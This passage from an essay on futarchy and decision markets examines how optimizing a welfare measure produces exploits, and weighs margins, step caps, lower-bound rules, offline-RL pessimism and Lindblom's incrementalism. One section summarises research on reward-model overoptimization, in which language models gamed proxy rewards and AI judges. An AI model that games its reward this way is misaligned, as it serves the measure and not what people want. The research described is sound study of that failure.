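They assume that the true gain varies more than the error, which keeps this expression positive. If the error varies more and harmful policies tend to have large positive errors, it can turn negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, each extra point of margin lowers true welfare by about a quarter of a point.

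### Overoptimized reward models

The best measurements of this effect come from language models. Developers train them against a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Like a national welfare measure, it is an imperfect measure of what people want.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold-standard" reward model so that they could check the true score cheaply. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its judgments and then optimized answers against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, but with enough optimization it stalled or fell, which they called overoptimization.

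Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve fits training methods with no separate reward model:

true gain = *d* × (*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* and *β* are fitted constants, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. The curve rises to a peak, then falls until the gain is back to zero when *d* is 2.7 times its value at the peak.

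A rule that accepts only the top fraction *q* of options has a KL divergence of log(1/*q*), so the margins of 0, 1 and 3 in the exploit example correspond to divergences of 0.7, 1.8 and 5.1. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test over a similar range, up to 5, picking the best of as many as 405 answers. Of the three reward models compared, the standard one gave the highest scores to the answers it picked, but the gold model scored those answers lower than the other two models' picks.

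Heavy tails may not cause the decline. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models seemed to be light-tailed, and light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't produce a decline. They suspect that the error depends on quality, so that answers with very large errors tend to be bad, but they can't rule out heavy tails in the models Gao and colleagues used. If they are right, reward models fail for much the same reason as the exploit example.

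Training a proxy on more data raises the best achievable true gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that this limit grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 40%. Optimizing harder than the data supports brings no further gain and risks a loss.

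A measure's accuracy on ordinary cases is also a poor guide to how well it will work as a target. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of AI judge for short stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But story-writing models trained with judges that gave only a verdict wrote higher-rated stories in seven of eight comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated model's stories had the same opening line, a fault that evidently did little to lower the gold model's ratings.

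The ranking of the judges is less certain than the gap between accuracy and usefulness. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and when Raychev and colleagues used another AI judge, it chose the verdict-only side in only 42 of 80 pairs. For a decision market, the concern is that testing a welfare measure on past policies wouldn't show how it performs on policies designed to raise it.

A country considers far fewer proposals than the thousands of candidate answers a language model can produce, but proposers also search before they submit anything, especially if approval pays a large reward. Twenty proposals submitted to a market may be the best of several thousand ideas.

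A country may still have reason to use its measure. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that even a measure with very little information about people's real goals can beat acting without information, provided it is well chosen and the system pursues it gently enough. Under their other conditions, pursuing it with full force ends in catastrophe. They call the middle course "Goldilocks' Law", but the theorem shows only that a good level of pressure exists, not how a country could find it.

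### Why a step cap can make the margin worse

A step cap reduces the damage from each exploit, but adding one to a margin can make the average adopted policy worse, because small policies rarely have large predicted gains. Suppose the cap allows only a third of any policy at a time, and all gains and losses shrink in proportion. Honest gains now have a standard deviation of a third of a point, so a margin of 1 has the same effect as a margin of 3 did before. Exploits rise from 6% of adoptions to 79%. Each exploit now causes a loss of only 3.3 points, but the average adopted policy loses 2.4 points, whereas without the cap it gained 0.85.

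The result is worse if the cap doesn't shrink the exploits. A minor change in how hospitals classify patients might raise measured welfare as much as a major reform would. Hanson's ban on policies that change the measurement might not cover such an indirect effect. If exploits keep their full size while honest policies shrink to a third, exploits make up 88% of adoptions at a margin of 1, and the average adopted policy loses 8.7 points.

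Reducing the margin in proportion to the step would restore the original 6% if prices were exact. But real prices are noisy, and the noise doesn't shrink just because the policy is smaller, so the road charge could pass as a whole but not in thirds. If the lowest margin that is safe given the noise is higher than the largest gain an honest policy can offer under the cap, hardly anything except exploits will pass.

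Hanson suggests bundling small decisions together, and also that the national market could hand some decisions to markets with narrower measures. A stadium too small to affect national welfare noticeably might still have a clear effect on regional welfare. Using a regional measure reduces price error by making small gains easier to detect, but it risks adding measure error because it leaves out more, such as harm to neighboring regions.

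### An upper limit on believable gains

If most of the very large predicted gains come from exploits, a country could reject proposals that predict them. In the original example, with no step cap, a proposal's expected true gain peaks at about 1.5 when its measured gain is about 1.9, and turns negative when its measured gain exceeds 2.58. Adopting only proposals with measured gains between 0 and 2.58 would produce a total true gain of 347 points, compared with 295 with no upper limit. The limit would block about five honest proposals and between six and seven of the ten exploits.

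The rule has to reject large predicted gains or send them for review. Trimming them is common in machine learning, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward can prevent the failure they describe. But in a pass-or-fail test with a margin of 1, a proposal whose predicted gain is trimmed from 8 to 3 still passes. Trimming would matter only in a contest where the highest prediction wins.

Proposers can also adapt to a known limit. If all ten exploits had measured gains just below 2.58, they would all pass, and the total true gain would fall to 281, slightly less than with no limit. The limit helps against designers only if an exploit with a smaller measured gain also does less damage, which the example doesn't assume.

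Some policies with very large measured gains may really be that good. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program that would no longer take huge profits and losses into account if its designers capped its reward. A few of the trials that Vivalt collected found very large effects, so a strict limit could block the policies that matter most. Setting the limit well would also require knowing how common exploits are and how large their measured gains tend to be, which is hard to learn from the measure they exploit.

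A limit probably works better as a trigger for review than as grounds for automatic rejection. Marklund and colleagues argue that designers can usually repair a flaw in an objective once someone has found it, but that there are too many possible flaws to list in advance. Reviewers would have an easier task, because they would only need to look for what the measure leaves out in one specific policy. But they could also delay the market's strongest recommendations, including any that threatened their own interests.

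## Adopting a policy only if a pessimistic estimate still favors it

A fixed margin demands the same predicted gain from every proposal, whether hundreds of traders have studied it or only three. A lower-bound rule sets the hurdle case by case. The country works out a pessimistic estimate of the gain and adopts the policy only if that estimate is still above zero:

adopt if *g* − *k* × *σ* > 0

Here *g* is the predicted gain, *σ* is the standard deviation of whatever makes the gain uncertain, and *k* sets the degree of pessimism. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, a *k* of 1.64 gives a bound that the gain has a 5% chance of falling below. Hanson's suggestion that the gap between prices be at least twice the bid-ask spread is a rough version of this rule, with the spread in place of *σ*. Unlike this rule, shrinkage justifies no margin when the average proposal is neutral.

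If several proposals compete, *k* has to be larger to allow for the optimizer's curse. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, recommend the policy with the highest lower bound, using a *k* large enough that the bounds for all the policies hold at once 95% of the time. For 20 proposals with independent errors, that *k* is 2.80. The chosen policy's bound needs no separate correction.

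### Three kinds of uncertainty, three verdicts

Whether the rule adopts a policy depends heavily on which uncertainty *σ* measures. Suppose the pass market for a rail subsidy settles at $62 and the fail market at $61, so the predicted gain is one point. The sizes below are invented.

| Source of uncertainty | Assumed size | Pessimistic estimate | Verdict | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
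| Noise in the prices | Standard deviation of 0.4 | 0.34 | Adopt | More trading |
| Spread of the gain across possible futures | Standard deviation of 4 | −5.58 | Reject | A less risky policy |
| Disagreement between forecasting models | Gains of 2.1, 1.3 and −0.4 | −0.4 (the lowest) | Reject | Better research |

Conversely, a cut in paperwork might do almost the same good in every future, but its market might be so thin that the price is unreliable. A bound based on price noise would then reject the policy, while a bound based on the spread of outcomes would accept it.

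Chernozhukov and colleagues state that their penalty covers only the imprecision of the estimate. Their 95% guarantee applies to the average welfare a policy would produce, so welfare in a particular year could still be much worse. That is probably the right guarantee for a country that adopts hundreds of small, unrelated policies, since good and bad luck will mostly cancel out. It is less reassuring for a single policy that could do lasting damage.

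None of the three bounds accounts for unmeasured values. Reclassifying hospital patients is almost certain to raise measured welfare, whereas a real hospital reform might fail, so a lower-bound rule could well favor the reclassification. One partial remedy is to forecast the gain under several definitions of welfare and use the lowest forecast. The rule would then reject the reclassification if at least one definition showed no gain from it.

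### The gain that nobody can observe

The ordinary welfare asset gives only an average for each branch, so bounding the spread of outcomes requires extra contracts. An exchange could sell contracts that each pay $1 if welfare lands in a given range, and cancel the trades if the country rejects the subsidy. Suppose the contracts for welfare below 58, from 58 to 62, from 62 to 66 and above 66 trade at 16, 34, 34 and 16 cents. Read as probabilities, these prices fit a normal distribution with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 4. A second set of contracts would give a distribution for the branch in which the country rejects the subsidy.

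A pessimistic rule relies on the contracts for very bad outcomes, and those contracts may attract few traders. With this distribution, a one-cent error in the price of a contract near the 5% point moves the bound by about 0.4 points.

A deeper problem is that two perfectly priced branches still don't reveal the distribution of the gain. The country either adopts the subsidy or rejects it, so nobody ever sees both outcomes, and no contract can pay out on the difference between them. The spread of the gain depends on whether the futures that are good with the subsidy would also have been good without it. Suppose welfare without the subsidy has a mean of 61 and a standard deviation of 4, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two outcomes:

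standard deviation of the gain = 4 × √(2 − 2*ρ*)

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gain | 5% bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.79 | −1.94 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | −5.58 |
| 0 | 5.66 | −8.31 |
| −1 | 8.00 | −12.16 |

Every row is consistent with exactly the same market prices. The subsidy passes only if the correlation is above about 0.988.

The table also assumes that the two outcomes are jointly normal, which the prices can't confirm either. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, trace the general problem to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and correct some of the published solutions. Under the general formula, the 5% bound in this example could be anywhere from −14.7 to 1.5. The upper figure can exceed the average gain of one point because the subsidy might help slightly more than that in 95% of futures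 and do great harm in the rest.

*Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) notes that such bounds are often too wide to be useful. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) credits Fan and Park with showing that conditioning on other observed facts never widens the bounds and may tighten them. For the subsidy, the exchange could open separate markets for each state of the world economy, which the subsidy doesn't affect. If the standard deviation within each state were 0.5 instead of 4, and the two outcomes were jointly normal there, the worst possible 5% bound would rise from −12.2 to −0.6. But the same traders would have to cover many more markets.

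Cui and Han (2023), in *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, study this rule for treatments given to many people. They would treat a group if a chosen quantile of the individual gains is positive, and they call a policymaker who picks a low quantile "prudent". Even a randomized experiment doesn't reveal that quantile, because no one's outcome is observed both with and without the treatment. So they consider every joint distribution of the two outcomes that fits the data and choose the rule that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice.

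An easier method is to compare the low quantiles of the two branches. The 5% point is 55.4 with the subsidy and 54.4 without it, so the subsidy passes. Cui and Han object that the person near the bottom with treatment may not be the person near the bottom without it. That objection seems weaker for a single country, which may want to know only how bad its bad futures would be under each policy, and markets can price that. A bound on the gain would also count the subsidy as harmful if it left the country at 64 when it could have been at 66. Such a bound suits a country that wants never to make things worse, but it requires a distribution that no market can supply.

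### Learning from a fixed record

AI researchers face a similar choice in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from a record of past decisions and can't try anything new. In this field, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

Philip Thomas and colleagues developed high-confidence policy improvement for this setting in 2015. The program estimates from the record how well a new policy would have done, calculates a lower bound on that estimate, and switches only if the bound is higher than the current policy's performance. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses such a rule for a driving program, which otherwise keeps its current policy. As *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes the method, the program can also test blends of the old and new policies, in steps of 10%, and pick the one with the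 highest lower bound.

Romain Laroche and colleagues, who wrote that 2017 paper, apply the default to each situation separately. Their program copies the old policy wherever the record contains too few examples of an action, and improves on it elsewhere. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as a practical alternative to methods whose formal guarantees need a lot of data about every action in every situation. Similarly, a country could adopt a policy only in the regions where it has good evidence.

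*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses one part of the data to propose a policy and another to check it, then adopts the policy only if a lower bound on the improvement is positive. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, this kept the rate of false approvals at or below 5%. A decision market usually has no such split because it uses the same prices to pick the winner and measure its gain. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) extend the idea to programs that keep learning as they act. They prove that the policy improves steadily if each update stays close enough to the current policy. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, their method matched or beat strong alternatives.

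Pessimism can also help a program choose among many options. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a penalty from the estimated value of each action, with larger penalties for actions that the record covers poorly. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 on average and appears 100 times in the record, while 20 others are worth 0 on average and appear once each. If single results have a standard deviation of 1, a program that picks the highest average chooses the good action about one time in a thousand. If it first subtracts three standard errors from each average, it chooses the good action more than 98% of the time.

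Jin and colleagues prove that, with the right penalty, how far the program falls short of the best policy depends only on how well the record covers that policy, so having little data on bad policies no longer increases the shortfall. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out the drawback that a pessimistic program avoids good options when it has little data on them.

The benefit also shrinks as data accumulate. In a simulation in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026), subtracting 0.75 standard deviations from each estimate raised the average result by 0.053 with the least data and by 0.004 with the most. The penalty cut the use of one poorly covered action from 49% to 23% with the least data, but with the most data the program rarely chose that action even without the penalty.

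These results support pessimism less strongly when there are only two options. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules by their regret, which is the shortfall from the best available option. In the worst case, all three did about equally well. They also considered the case where the record covers a random subset of the options well and barely covers the rest. With ten options, half of them well covered, pessimism had the better guarantee in at least 99.6% of cases. With two options, it had the better guarantee in 50% of cases, and in simulations pessimism and optimism were equally likely to do better.

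Many decision markets compare just one proposal with the status quo. The status quo is usually the better known of the two, so pessimism mostly means keeping it. That helps only if the status quo tends to be the better option, which depends on how good the average proposal is.

Taking the worst of several models can also make every option look equally bad if the set of models is too broad. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that many pessimistic methods amount to planning against the worst model in a set. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example in which the worst-case score is zero for both available answers, so a pessimistic rule gives no basis for choosing between them. In a decision market, a country that consults enough models will probably find one that forecasts a loss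 for any proposal, so it will always keep the status quo.

### The objection to favoring the status quo

A 5% bound on price noise leads to the same decision as a standard significance test, which approves a new treatment only when the data would be surprising if it were no better than the old one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, repeats three objections to such tests that he made with Aleksey Tetenov in 2016. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of approving a treatment that is no better but a 10–20% chance of missing one that is better, and nothing in the theory justifies treating the two errors so differently. The tests also don't account for how much harm each error does, and they compare only two treatments at a time.

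The 5% rule protects much more against adopting bad policies than against rejecting good ones, as measured by the chance of each error times the welfare lost. Suppose price noise has a standard deviation of one point. If the country adopts every policy with a positive predicted gain, its expected loss from error is at most 0.17 points, whether the true gain is positive or negative. The 5% rule's hurdle of 1.64 points lowers the largest expected loss from adopting a bad policy to 0.008 points, but raises the largest expected loss from rejecting a good one to 0.84. A country that wants to limit its worst expected loss should choose this hurdle only if it considers a point lost by acting about 100 times as bad as a point lost by doing nothing.

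*Smaller clinical trials for decision making* shows that a significance test can have little bearing on the decision. It reanalyzed a trial in which the treatment saved money and improved health. With fewer patients, the result was more likely to miss statistical significance, but the conclusion about whether to adopt the treatment hardly changed.

Manski sets out three standard rules for choosing under uncertainty. Under expected value, you choose the option with the highest average welfare. Under maximin, you choose the one with the best worst case, and under minimax regret, the one with the smallest maximum regret. The three rules can lead to three different choices. Suppose the country can keep its roads free, charge drivers half the planned rate or charge the full rate, and traders put the chance that drivers will switch to rail at 70%.

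| Option | Welfare if drivers switch | Welfare if they don't | Expected welfare | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 66 − 6 = 60 | 60 | 60.0 | 60 | 6 |
| Half rate | 63 | 58 | 61.5 | 58 | 3 |
| Full rate | 66 | 55 | 62.7 | 55 | 5 |

The full rate has the highest expected value, no charge is the maximin choice, and the half rate is the minimax-regret choice. If the country could charge the full rate in only some regions, and the effects were additive, the full rate would apply to 6/11 of the country under Manski's formula, and the largest regret would fall to 2.7.

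The lower-bound rule gives the same answer as maximin here. Maximin depends only on the five points the full rate might lose, while minimax regret also counts the six points the country might forgo by keeping its roads free. Manski recommends minimax regret for planners who have no credible probabilities. However, *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026), a review of the field, notes that the worst cases behind minimax regret's guarantees are often implausible, and suggests dropping those that the data have ruled out.

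A decision market's prices provide probabilities. A country that trusts them has good reason to use expected value and adopt the full rate. The case for maximin or minimax regret is strongest when the prices come from a few traders or from someone with a stake in the result.

### When a safe default justifies caution

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, defend lower bounds as guarantees that an analyst can give a decision maker. In one example, a government has a noisy estimate of how much a job training program helps. If it wants the strongest guarantee on welfare, it should run the program only when the lower bound is above zero. If it wants a guarantee on regret, using the same data and a standard confidence interval, it should run the program whenever the estimate is above zero, however much confidence it demands. So the choice between a cautious rule and a neutral one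 can depend entirely on whether a missed benefit counts as a loss.

Andrews and Chen base their case for caution on ambiguity aversion, a dislike of choices whose probabilities are unknown. Their decision maker can't check the analyst's work but has a default option with a known loss. Losses run from 0 to 1. Suppose the default's loss is 0.40, and the analyst gives an upper limit on a new policy's loss that is correct at least 95% of the time. If the decision maker adopts the policy only when that limit is 0.40 or less, her expected loss can't exceed 0.43, whatever the true probabilities are. A decision maker who cared only about the worst case would never adopt a new policy. For one who also gives some weight to her own beliefs, they find that the best rule is either never to adopt or to compromise between the strict limit and her own expectations.

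The argument works only if the default's effects are known, and the effects of the status quo often aren't. In the rail example, welfare without the subsidy was exactly as uncertain as welfare with it. A country whose pension fund is running out of money has even less reason to treat inaction as safe. In such cases, ambiguity aversion could count against keeping the current policy.

*A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) reviews a different defense of significance tests, by Tetenov. It applies when proposers know whether their policy is harmful and pay to have it tested. To protect itself in the worst case, a regulator must make harmful proposals unprofitable by keeping their chance of approval no higher than the cost of the test divided by the value of approval to the proposer.

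Hanson's $100,000 fee, refunded ten times over on approval, would set that limit at 10% for a proposer with no other stake. If price noise is normally distributed, the country would need a *k* of 1.28. A company that stood to gain another $9 million from approval would break even at a 1% chance of approval, so the country would need a *k* of 2.33. On this account, the right amount of pessimism depends on the proposer's interests as well as on the noise, and a higher fee could allow less pessimism.

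## The case for small steps in public policy

A step cap, unlike a lower-bound rule, doesn't depend on an estimate of how wrong the forecast might be. The best-known argument for small steps predates decision markets. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Charles Lindblom, an economist at Yale, defended officials' existing practice of making small changes against critics who wanted them to plan more thoroughly.

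### Choosing without a master plan

Lindblom used the name "root method" for the textbook approach to policy, in which officials settle their goals, list the policies that might serve those goals, use theory to work out every consequence and pick the best policy. He thought nobody could do this for a complex problem. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), he pointed out that the US federal budget document ran to 2,000 pages, not counting many thousands of pages of committee hearings.

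Under his alternative, the branch method, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one and study only the differences. They don't need a theory of what causes delinquency to choose between two procedures for juvenile courts. They can look at what happened after similar changes in the past, make a choice, see how it turns out and choose again.

Policymakers also choose goals and means together. Lindblom observed that many analysts can't say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they compare specific policies that offer different amounts of each. For the same reason, legislators can agree on a sales tax while disagreeing about its purpose.

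This is awkward for futarchy, in which parliament has to set the weights in the welfare measure before any market opens. But it also suggests a reason for a step cap. Weights chosen under today's conditions may be about right for small changes and badly wrong for large ones. Suppose the country introduces a fraction *s* of the road charge:

measured gain = 1.5*s*

true gain = 1.5*s* − 2*s*²

Adopting a third of the charge gives a measured gain of 0.50 points and a true gain of 0.28, while adopting all of it gives a measured gain of 1.50 and a true loss of 0.50. The error in the measured gain grows with the square of the step, so a step one-third the size has one-ninth the error. But if nobody revises the weights after the first third, the other two thirds will pass just as easily, and the country will still be 0.50 points worse off.

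### The argument, premise by premise

The philosopher Karl Popper defended "piecemeal engineering" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A piecemeal reformer tackles a specific evil, changes one institution and compares the results with what she expected. Popper contrasted this with rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint, where so much changes at once that nobody can tell which change did the harm.

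Popper's reforms could still be large, and his examples included health insurance and educational reform. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he wrote that piecemeal engineering differed from utopian engineering less in scale than in caution and readiness for surprises. *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), by Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke, recommended the incremental method specifically for small changes that people understand poorly, and treated well-understood technical decisions separately.

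Turning these ideas into an argument for a step cap takes four premises:

- People know most about policies close to current practice.
- Errors grow with the size of a change.
- People can detect small errors and correct them.
- Somebody does correct them.

To support the claim about knowledge, Lindblom wrote that economic theory could predict what would go wrong in an economy without money or prices, but not the effects of a policy restricting business mergers. However, a policy that is new to one country may be familiar in another. Singapore, for example, has charged drivers to enter its center since 1975. Lindblom advised administrators to seek out analysts who had worked with a different series of past policies. A decision market makes this easier because anyone with foreign experience can trade.

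Even if errors grow with distance from the status quo, a country may gain by considering distant policies. Suppose the true gains of small reforms have a standard deviation of 1 point and those of large reforms a standard deviation of 3, with both averaging zero. Price noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points for small reforms and 3 for large ones. A country that correctly shrinks the predicted gains toward zero to allow for this noise, and adopts only the proposals that still look good, gains an average of 0.36 points per small proposal it considers and 0.85 per large one. Large reforms do better even though their forecasts are six times as noisy, because the country can reject the ones that look bad and the good ones are worth much more. Small reforms would be the better source of proposals only if large ones lost more than about 1.3 points on average.

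That calculation leaves out unmeasured values, which are the better reason to fear large steps. Still, it illustrates why poor knowledge of distant options isn't enough to justify small steps. Bendor (1995) built a formal model of Lindblom's theory in *A Model of Muddling Through* and found that the claimed advantage of searching near current policy fails in many realistic settings.

Small errors are also hard to detect. Suppose welfare varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 point for reasons unrelated to the policy, and statisticians know what its average would have been without the policy. They need two annual readings for an effect of 1.5 points to reach two standard errors, and 16 for an effect of 0.5 points. A huge reform does make it hard to identify causes, as Popper argued, but a tiny one may have no visible effect. Introducing the full charge in a third of the regions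 would be more informative than introducing a third of the charge everywhere. Whether the two count as steps of equal size depends on how the cap measures size.

Lindblom relied on "watchdogs" to correct policy mistakes. An agency or pressure group that cares about a neglected value will try to block the harm or repair it later, and he argued that small changes make both easier. In his example of a highway program, the president's advisers ignore the effect on churchgoing. Years later, church leaders notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back, perhaps without connecting the problem to the roads.

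Under futarchy, the church leaders couldn't bargain over the road program as they could with a legislature. They would need parliament to add a term to the welfare measure, or traders to expect parliament to add one soon enough for Hanson's delayed veto to apply. A step cap would give them more time but no new way to be heard. Lindblom conceded that even in ordinary politics his method had no built-in safeguard for all relevant values.

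According to *Assessing incrementalism*, one of the theory's founding assumptions is that governments can reverse small decisions, but work on path dependency has challenged this. Path dependency means that early choices make alternatives harder to switch to later, for example because people have bought houses along the new road. Bendor found that repeated attempts at the same problem help when policies in different areas don't conflict, or conflict only in certain ways, but that other realistic kinds of conflict can remove this benefit.

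### What the critics said

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom in 1964 that small steps work only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the available remedies are changing much. If a pension fund is about to run out of money, adjusting its rules slightly may not help. Dror also feared that Lindblom had given officials a respectable excuse for inertia.

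The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in 1967 that a few fundamental decisions often set the limits for small ones. When the Korean War began, US defense spending rose from about 5% of national output to about 10%. It stayed near that level for years, so later budgets looked incremental only because the big decision had come first. Etzioni recommended "mixed scanning", in which officials review the whole field broadly and then examine a few areas in detail. He also objected that bargaining between existing groups favors the powerful, which weakens Lindblom's case for watchdogs.

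In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom answered his critics by arguing that frequent small steps could transform a policy faster than a rare large reform. For example, a tax that rises by 5% a year will be 63% higher after ten years. He agreed that American government was too slow on some serious problems, but he blamed the number of people who could veto a change. *Lindblom's lament* attributes the gap between his theory and the results that disappointed him to the persistent pull of the status quo, which a margin would strengthen.

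### Two peaks and a valley

Lindblom also admitted that his method could miss excellent policies because past steps didn't lead towards them. Suppose a city has six main roads and can put bus lanes on any number of them. The first two lanes relieve the worst bottlenecks. The next two take space from drivers before the bus network is good enough to replace their cars, and the last two complete the network.

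| Roads with bus lanes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 60 | 61.5 | 63 | 59 | 58 | 64 | 68 |

If the city can change only one or two roads at a time and judges each step by its immediate effect, it stops at two roads and never reaches 68. With a cap of three, it could move from two roads to five, but that gains only one point, so if the city requires a margin of 1.2 points, it needs a cap of at least four.

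A decision market might still cross the valley. If the welfare asset pays out on conditions ten years from now, traders pricing the third bus lane will consider how likely the city is to finish the network. Suppose that after approving the lane the city either finishes the network or stops at three roads, and that rejecting it leaves the city at two for good. The third lane then has a positive predicted gain if the chance of finishing exceeds 44%, and it meets the margin of 1.2 if the chance is at least 58%. A step cap does less damage if the payout depends on conditions far enough in the future and traders trust future governments to continue, but distant payouts tie up traders' money for longer.

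A step cap can also block reforms that work only in combination. Suppose a country has an electricity monopoly with controlled prices, and welfare is 60. Freeing prices alone lets the monopoly overcharge, and welfare falls to 58. Breaking up the monopoly alone leaves the new companies unable to cover their costs, and welfare falls to 59. Doing both raises it to 65. If the cap forces the country to consider the reforms separately, and traders don't expect the second to follow the first, the market will reject both. Each rejection would look like evidence against that reform, even though adopting both would raise welfare.

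In other cases there is no workable halfway stage. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in September 1967, because a trial with a tenth of the cars would have caused collisions. In *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975), the political scientist Paul Schulman argued that projects like crewed spaceflight have to reach a critical size before they produce much, and tend to decline once they stop growing. NASA's annual spending rose from about $0.4 billion in 1960 to $5 billion in 1965. The cap would rule out a successful moon program as well as a failed one.

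### How budgets actually change

Budgets provide a long record of the size of policy changes. In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), Aaron Wildavsky argued that last year's budget is the main influence on this year's, and that officials mostly argue over a small increase or decrease. In the figures he cited for 37 US domestic agencies over 12 years, about a third of the annual changes were within 5%, just over half were within 10%, and nearly three-quarters were within 30%.

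These figures support small steps less strongly than Wildavsky's theory suggests. A 30% change in one year isn't small, and a 10% cap would have ruled out nearly half the changes in his sample. We also can't tell from the figures whether the agencies with small changes did better.

In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Bryan Jones and colleagues later found that the distribution of budget changes had the same shape in several Western democracies. It had more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than a normal distribution. They call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, because long periods of near-stability end in sudden jumps.

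They argue that this happens because governments have limited attention and laws are hard to change, so pressure builds until it overcomes the resistance. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen found some support for this in 2003, when they compared stages of American policymaking. Changes were more uneven at stages where acting was harder, with budgets among the most uneven. But wars and recessions also arrive suddenly, and would cause large jumps even in a government that adjusted without delay. Delayed adjustment probably causes some of the jumps, but we can't tell how many from the shape of the distribution.

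If blocked adjustment does matter, a margin could cause the same pattern in a decision market, and adding a step cap could make the delay much longer. Suppose the amount a country should spend on flood defenses rises by 4 units a year, and the annual cost of spending too little is the square of the shortfall. Each year the market compares the current budget with the best increase the cap allows, and approves the increase if it would reduce that year's cost by at least the margin.

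| Rule | First increase | Shortfall in the long run | Average annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of 400, no cap | Year 5 | 0 to 16 | 96 |
| Margin of 400, cap of 5 units | Year 11 | 38 to 42 | 1,602 |
| Margin of 100, cap of 5 units | Year 4 | 8 to 12 | 102 |

With no cap, the country does nothing for four years and then raises spending by 20 units. The cap prevents that jump, but a single 5-unit step saves too little to meet the old margin until the shortfall is more than twice the size that triggers the jump. The country then makes a small increase in four years out of five, which keeps pace with rising needs but never closes the shortfall. This policy looks cautious but costs almost 17 times as much as the jumps would. Cutting the margin to a quarter of its size, to match the smaller step, removes nearly all of the extra cost.

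But lowering the margin lets more price noise through, and it doesn't help if needs grow faster than the cap allows. If needs rose by 6 units a year, the shortfall under a 5-unit cap would grow by 1 unit every year. A sudden rise of 60 units after a major flood would take 12 years to meet, even if needs then stopped growing. Parliament could keep the power to suspend the cap in emergencies, but the country would then make its largest changes without the cap, when its welfare measure is least likely to be accurate.

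## Measuring how large a policy change is

The designers of a step cap have to choose a baseline and a distance measure, which turns the difference between a policy and the baseline into a number. These choices determine, for example, whether charging every driver a third of the planned rate is as large a step as charging the full rate in a third of the regions.

### Three baselines for one bus subsidy

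Suppose a country has 100 rural bus routes and operators are closing 10 a year. A subsidy would keep all 100 open. The country could measure how large a change the subsidy makes against today's network, or against a forecast, made today, of the network without the subsidy. It could also make a new forecast each year, starting from that year's network and assuming the subsidy stops at once.

| Year | Routes with the subsidy | Routes without it | Distance from the present state | Distance from the original forecast | Distance from the yearly forecast |
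|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 10 |

The present state is a poor baseline here because the network is already shrinking. Suppose a cap meant to limit government intervention allows a change of at most 20 routes from the current network. The subsidy counts as no change because it keeps the current routes, but leaving the operators alone exceeds the cap in the third year, when 30 routes have gone. The government would then have to intervene to comply with the cap.

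The original forecast avoids this, but by year 3 the country has 30 more routes than forecast and can stay within the cap only by closing 10 routes it has just paid to save. Under the yearly forecast, each renewal keeps open 10 routes that would otherwise have closed, which is always within the cap. But these steps add up, and after five years the network has 50 more routes than it would have had without the renewals.

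A decision market provides something close to the yearly forecast, because each new proposal gets its own fail market. The fail price also reflects whatever parliament would probably do instead, so "without the policy" can include other action. But the ordinary fail market prices only welfare, so measuring a change in bus routes would take a separate pair of markets.

### Impact penalties in simulated worlds

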